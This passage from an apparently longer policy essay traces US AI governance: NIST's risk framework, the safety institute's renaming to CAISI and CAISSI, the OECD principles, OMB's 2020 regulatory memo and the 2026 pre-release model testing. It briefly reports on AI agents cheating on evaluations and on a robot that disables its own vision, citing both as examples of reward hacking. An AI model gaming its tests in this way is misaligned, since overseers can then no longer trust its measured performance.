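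NIST's framework doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or require anyone to pass a test. This makes it useful to very different organizations, but a company can carry out all four functions and still release a dangerous product.

Governments have built on NIST's framework. In a 2023 order, Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate it into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, gave some legal protection to companies that followed the framework, and in 2025 Texas gave similar protection to companies that followed NIST's companion guide to generative AI. These state laws give companies a practical reason to use NIST's work that most voluntary guidance lacks.

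The framework's effect on behavior is harder to establish. Lawrence and colleagues pointed out that organizations adopt it voluntarily and have no general duty to report whether they did. A company that says it follows the framework may have changed how it tests its products or only renamed its existing practices.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. OSTP, which includes the CTO, helped write the plan and so still has a say in NIST's work on AI.

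### The AI Safety Institute and its successors

NIST took on a more direct role in AI safety in November 2023, when the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the agency to evaluate advanced models. The following year, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release. The institute grew out of Biden's 2023 order rather than the 2019 initiative, but both were based on the belief that NIST could measure whether AI was trustworthy.

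In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Slides from NIST (2025) described the new center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. By March 2026, according to NIST (2026), its priorities included spreading the use of American AI, tracking competition with China and protecting AI systems from attack. After Trump's September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

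The center still does safety work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page commits it to evaluating "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Loss of human control isn't on the list, but the center's research blog has covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a problem close to the reward hacking that the 2016 report described. The page also gives CAISSI the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An agency with both jobs could be reluctant to publish findings that make American models look dangerous.

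CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026, the administration removed a new director, Collin Burns, within days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realizing Burns had worked for Anthropic, with which it was in a legal fight. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director.

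The center was also short of money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News ran in November as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The center had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

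### The move toward the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would start reporting to Kratsios, as head of OSTP, and to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made AI decisions.

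The Associated Press reported, less specifically, that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to an unnamed "office of the White House", according to two former officials. This could be the October plan in a looser form or a separate arrangement, so it doesn't establish that OSTP now supervises the center. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page still describes the center as reporting directly to NIST's director.

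Critics of the move fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. They have a point, because CAISI has a role in the administration's system for testing advanced models before release, and its warnings are of little use if they don't reach someone who can act on them.

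So far, more evidence supports the critics' view. Burns's removal showed that the White House was already willing to intervene in the center's staffing, and the public reports had stopped before the new arrangement became known. The promised benefits haven't appeared in any announced budget. But the center could work closely with the White House without being secretive. If CAISI began publishing its test results again, including unflattering ones about American models, much of the worry about its independence would go away.

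The arrangement may already have changed, because Clayton, the AI czar, has since taken over Cairncross's job on an acting basis. If the October plan still holds, Clayton would share oversight of the center with Kratsios. Congress could make CAISSI more secure by writing it into law and authorizing its funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would do both, and the House science committee advanced it in June.

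## The OECD principles of 2019 and the regulatory guidance of 2020

In 2019 and 2020, the CTO's office promoted two sets of principles for AI. The first, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, advises governments and anyone who builds or runs AI systems. The second was memorandum M-21-06, in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told US agencies how to approach regulation of AI in the private sector. The OECD principles are soft law, meaning principles or guidance that shape conduct but are not legally enforceable. M-21-06 encouraged agencies to consider soft law before writing new rules.

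### What Americans contributed to the OECD principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for trustworthy AI. They cover widely shared growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. It also contains five recommendations for governments on research, data and computing, policy, workers' skills and international cooperation.

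An OECD committee agreed in May 2018 to form a group of more than 50 experts, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. In March, the committee approved a draft based on the group's work, and ministers adopted it on May 22.

The OECD's list of the experts includes three US officials: Adam Murray of the State Department, Fiona Alexander of the Commerce Department, and Jim Kurose of the National Science Foundation, who was also OSTP's assistant director for AI. Kurose co-led the subgroup on the AI system lifecycle, the stages a system goes through from design to retirement. None of the three held a title in the CTO's office.

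In a speech the day before the OECD adopted the principles, reproduced on the website LittleSis, Kratsios, then the deputy CTO, said American officials had worked with other governments to "advance discussions and draft the principles". He also said the text called for "light touch" policy, a phrase that doesn't appear in it. Fortune (2019) saw US support for the principles as a sign of Kratsios's influence, although it dismissed them as "mostly fluffy stuff". That is some evidence that he helped win over an administration wary of international agreements, but not that his team wrote the text.

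According to *US to endorse new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (Delcker, 2019), US officials reportedly worked more closely with the OECD because they feared that the European Union's privacy law would become a global standard. The principles left open whether AI needed binding rules, which suited the administration, but the OECD had reached a similar view for its own reasons. Anne Carblanc, who oversaw the drafting for the OECD, thought that AI affected too many industries for one set of rules and that existing law already covered much of it.

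*U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (Alexander, 2019) says that the agreement was in line with Trump's executive order on AI. However, Trump signed the order in the same month that the expert group finished its meetings, so the order probably came too late to be the source of most of the agreement's text.

### How other governments used them

In June 2019, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. By December 2023, 46 countries had signed up to the OECD version, eight of them from outside the organization. In a review of the principles' first five years, the OECD (2024) found that 41 of the 46 had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. This is weak evidence that the principles influenced those strategies, because almost any strategy would match principles this broad.

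The OECD's definition of an AI system has had a clearer effect. The organization revised it in November 2023, partly to cover systems that generate text and images, and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both adopted the new version. US officials had reportedly turned to the OECD to limit Europe's influence over technology rules, but its definition now helps determine which systems the AI Act covers. The CTO's office deserves little credit for this, because the OECD revised the definition four years after the original agreement, while the post of CTO was vacant.

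NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also drew on American work at the OECD. Murray became the first chair of the OECD's new network of AI experts in 2020. His *The OECD Network of Experts on AI* explained that one of the network's groups would develop a way to classify AI systems. NIST later used the OECD's classification and a simplified version of the lifecycle that Kurose's subgroup had worked on. According to an OECD record, Lynne Parker, a deputy CTO, spoke at one of the network's sessions, but Murray and Kurose have a stronger claim to this influence than anyone in the CTO's office.

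The OECD revised the principles more broadly in May 2024. The principles now call for people to be able to override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". This provision is the closest the principles come to addressing loss of human control, although it also applies to a faulty chatbot. The revision also added passages on misinformation and environmental sustainability.

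### From the Global Partnership to rejecting global governance

Kratsios had a more visible part in the next agreement, the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France had proposed as a forum where governments and outside experts would work on responsible AI. The United States was the only member of the G7 group of large democracies to hold out, according to an Associated Press story carried by LatestLY. It changed course in May 2020, when it held the G7 presidency, and joined at the launch.

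Kratsios, then the CTO, said democracies needed shared principles to counter China, whose companies were trying to shape United Nations standards on facial recognition and surveillance. He had argued similarly in The Wall Street Journal (2020) the day before the launch. He was the public face of the reversal, but the administration's wider rivalry with China may have mattered more than his advocacy.

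In September 2025, as director of OSTP, Kratsios took a harder line. He told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", Axios (2025) reported. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

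Kratsios used broader wording at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026: "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he accused the UN's new dialogue on AI of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". He told other governments that putting their people first did not mean joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination. Instead, he offered them help adopting American AI, including loans, technical volunteers and a program to connect their companies' products to American systems.

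Kratsios rejected international authority over AI and forums that concentrate on its dangers, but not all rules or all cooperation. In the same speech, he supported regulation of particular industries and uses, and announced work on technical standards for AI agents. The OECD principles are compatible with this position because each government decides how to apply them.

Still, his attitude to such agreements had changed. In 2019, he had called the adoption of non-binding principles a "historic step". The OECD text also urges governments to work together in global forums and to reduce inequality. In New Delhi, however, he listed equity and climate among the "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that lead to centralized control.

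The current CTO, Ethan Klein, told MeriTalk that exporting American technology could encourage allies to regulate AI by industry and use, as the United States does. Officials were trying to distill that approach into a set of principles. Publishing them could be the office's most direct attempt to shape foreign AI policy since 2019.

### What OMB told agencies

The 2019 executive order had given OMB until August of that year to write its guidance on regulation. OMB asked for public comments on a draft in January 2020, and its director, Russell Vought, signed the final version on November 17, two weeks after Trump lost the election. Vought (2020), in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, set out ten principles:

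| Principle | What agencies should do |
|---|---|
| Public trust | Promote reliable AI, because people are less likely to adopt systems they distrust |
| Public participation | Let people comment throughout the making of a rule |
| Scientific integrity | Use good evidence and explain why a rule is needed |
| Risk assessment | Decide which risks are acceptable instead of trying to remove them all |
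| Benefits and costs | Compare AI with whatever it would replace |
| Flexibility | Regulate how well a system performs, not how it is designed |
| Fairness | Ask whether AI would increase or reduce discrimination |
| Disclosure | Judge case by case what people need to know |
| Safety and security | Consider failures, attacks and misuse throughout a system's life |
| Coordination | Consult other agencies and keep policies consistent |

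Vought told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard". There is a good argument for this instruction. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, banning them until they never crash could lead to more deaths. The argument is weaker where AI creates a new danger, because there is no current system to compare it with. In those cases, OMB told agencies to consider the costs of not using AI.

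Instead of regulating, agencies could do nothing, publish guidance for an industry, run pilot programs that exempted companies from existing rules, rely on technical standards that industry had helped write, or promote voluntary frameworks for managing risk. OMB also encouraged agencies to consider using their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative" state laws.

The final text differed from the draft in ways that affected safety. The draft had explicitly excluded "strong" AI, such as systems that could match people across many tasks or improve their own general abilities. Vought removed that sentence but kept the focus on narrow AI, so the change had little practical effect. He also removed a statement that training data must be good enough for a system's intended use, and added that regulations "presumably should permit" an AI application that reduced an existing risk.

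An appendix to the guidance described a central problem in AI safety. When people delegate decisions to AI, the AI's pursuit of its assigned goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". The 2016 report's example of a cleaning robot that switches off its own vision illustrates the same basic problem. But OMB treated the problem as one more risk for agencies to weigh, and suggested backup systems and ways to detect and correct errors.

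### How the guidance would apply to a medical device

Before the draft came out, Kratsios told Fox Business that the guidance would cover what officials should consider when "FDA is approving a medical diagnostic", according to HSToday. The final guidance mainly concerned how agencies make rules and policies, and applied only as far as the law permitted. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still had to follow the laws governing product approval.

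If the FDA were considering a new rule for software that looks for lung cancer in chest scans, it would first have to identify a problem that existing regulations, state laws and hospitals' own precautions didn't solve. If doctors were relying on the software for patients unlike those in its tests, for example, the FDA would have to ask whether published guidance or an industry testing standard would be enough.

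Next, the FDA would compare the software with current practice. If radiologists missed 100 of every 1,000 cancers and the software missed 70, OMB's presumption would favor allowing it. But the FDA would also have to consider whether the software made different kinds of mistakes. It might find more cancers but send many more healthy people for biopsies, or do better on average but worse for women. The guidance didn't settle how many extra biopsies were acceptable to catch one more cancer, or whether an average gain could justify harm to one group.

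The agency would then consider what patients should be told, how an attacker might tamper with the software and what doctors would do if it failed. If the agency still wanted a rule, it would estimate the costs and benefits of the alternatives, in dollars where possible, and seek public comments. The rule should probably set a minimum accuracy, both overall and for different groups of patients, without prescribing how companies build the software.

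Most of this is ordinary practice for a careful regulator. The guidance could matter more when the evidence was uncertain, because an agency had to justify acting, while not acting took much less work.

### The agency plans and the evaluations

OMB gave agencies until May 17, 2021, to submit plans for following the guidance. Biden was president by then, so the work fell to a new administration, as the law firm Wiley noted in *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*. The Stanford researchers found that few agencies published a plan, and the Energy Department's plan had nothing to report in any section.

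OMB's template may have discouraged fuller answers. It had sections for an agency's laws specifically on AI, the information it collected, important uses of AI, rules that held AI back and planned regulations, but none for harms that existing rules failed to prevent. An agency could therefore complete every section without considering whether the public needed more protection.

In December 2020, Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the guidance reasoned and its scope sensible, but warned about its long-term effect on regulation. The guidance's wording partly supports this criticism. OMB mentioned discrimination, privacy, accidents and misuse, but it told agencies that they "must" avoid needlessly hampering innovation, while it generally said they "should" consider safety and fairness.

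The policy analyst Adam Thierer found that the Obama and Trump administrations shared a light-touch approach based on soft law, which he approved of. The documents support his finding of continuity. The 2016 report advised regulators to start with existing rules and to consider the risks that AI reduced as well as those it added, and OMB built its guidance around the same two ideas. This continuity doesn't show that the approach was a good one. American companies led the world in AI during these years, but they also had more investment, computing power and research talent than most of their rivals, so light regulation was not necessarily the cause of their success.

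Huw Roberts and colleagues compared the aims of the US and EU strategies with their progress, and were more critical of the United States. The missing agency plans support their doubts about whether the US government was carrying out its promises. Their comparison is less conclusive about results because they published it in 2021, three years before the EU adopted its AI Act, and could not assess how well that law worked in practice.

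### The approach in Trump's second term

Trump's January 2025 order aimed to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, reusing a phrase that his 2019 order had applied to American leadership. The new order directed officials to look for policies made under Biden's 2023 order that stood in the way, and it commissioned the AI Action Plan.

The plan, published that July, was organized around innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships. It recommended "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test products under relaxed rules. These sandboxes closely resemble the pilot programs in M-21-06. As the president's science adviser, Kratsios was one of three officials responsible for the plan, and he became one of its main public advocates. Kratsios (2025), in *AI've Got a Plan*, told a Senate subcommittee that the plan built on Trump's "first steps" in 2018. His testimony is good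 evidence that he saw the plan as a continuation of his earlier work, but it doesn't show how much of the plan he wrote.

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a four-page framework for a national AI law. Axios' *Kratsios says Trump AI push won't raise power bills* (2026) described Kratsios as the official responsible for turning Trump's AI orders into policy, and found that the framework left old disputes over child safety and state laws unresolved. Kratsios called the framework "the start of a conversation with Congress", according to GovCIO Media. OMB had also been worried about conflicting state laws in 2020, and suggested that agencies use their existing powers against them.

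### The test of June 2026

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to give the government access to advanced models before release. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* says the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of how well a model could carry out cyberattacks. The agencies would also design a process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to be covered. Participation was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any intention to require licenses.

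Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. One was Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the action a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Both models were available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

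The government had a serious reason to be cautious. A model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software could harm people who never chose to use it, and a company racing to release it might underestimate that danger. M-21-06 allowed exceptions to public participation for national security, and it was written for narrow AI, so the June actions didn't clearly break the 2020 guidance.

The administration's interventions departed from the main ideas of OMB's guidance, which had wanted agencies to explain why they needed to act, compare the costs and benefits, and keep their policies predictable. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary form of licensing and suggested that the administration was punishing Anthropic for seeking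 limits on military uses of Claude. That dispute was real, but its existence doesn't prove that it motivated the ban.

Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions about the system's effect. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it as involuntary approval before release. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it voluntary "in name only". "Licensing" fairly describes the pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI, but two cases don't show that every developer needs permission.

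Sources disagree about whether the June 2026 order breaks with Trump's earlier approach. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* presents it as a continuation of his preference for broad personal discretion over ordinary rules. That fits his wider style of government, but the order is a large change from M-21-06, which was meant to limit agencies' discretion with published principles and economic analysis.

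In another article on the same site, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued that the order contained the elements of a workable system but should have made it mandatory. Mandatory rules could be fairer than informal pressure if they were public, applied equally to every company and allowed appeals. But they could also delay useful models and favor companies that can afford the paperwork, which was one of OMB's concerns in 2020.

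The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, who could see it or whether companies could share covered models with other governments.
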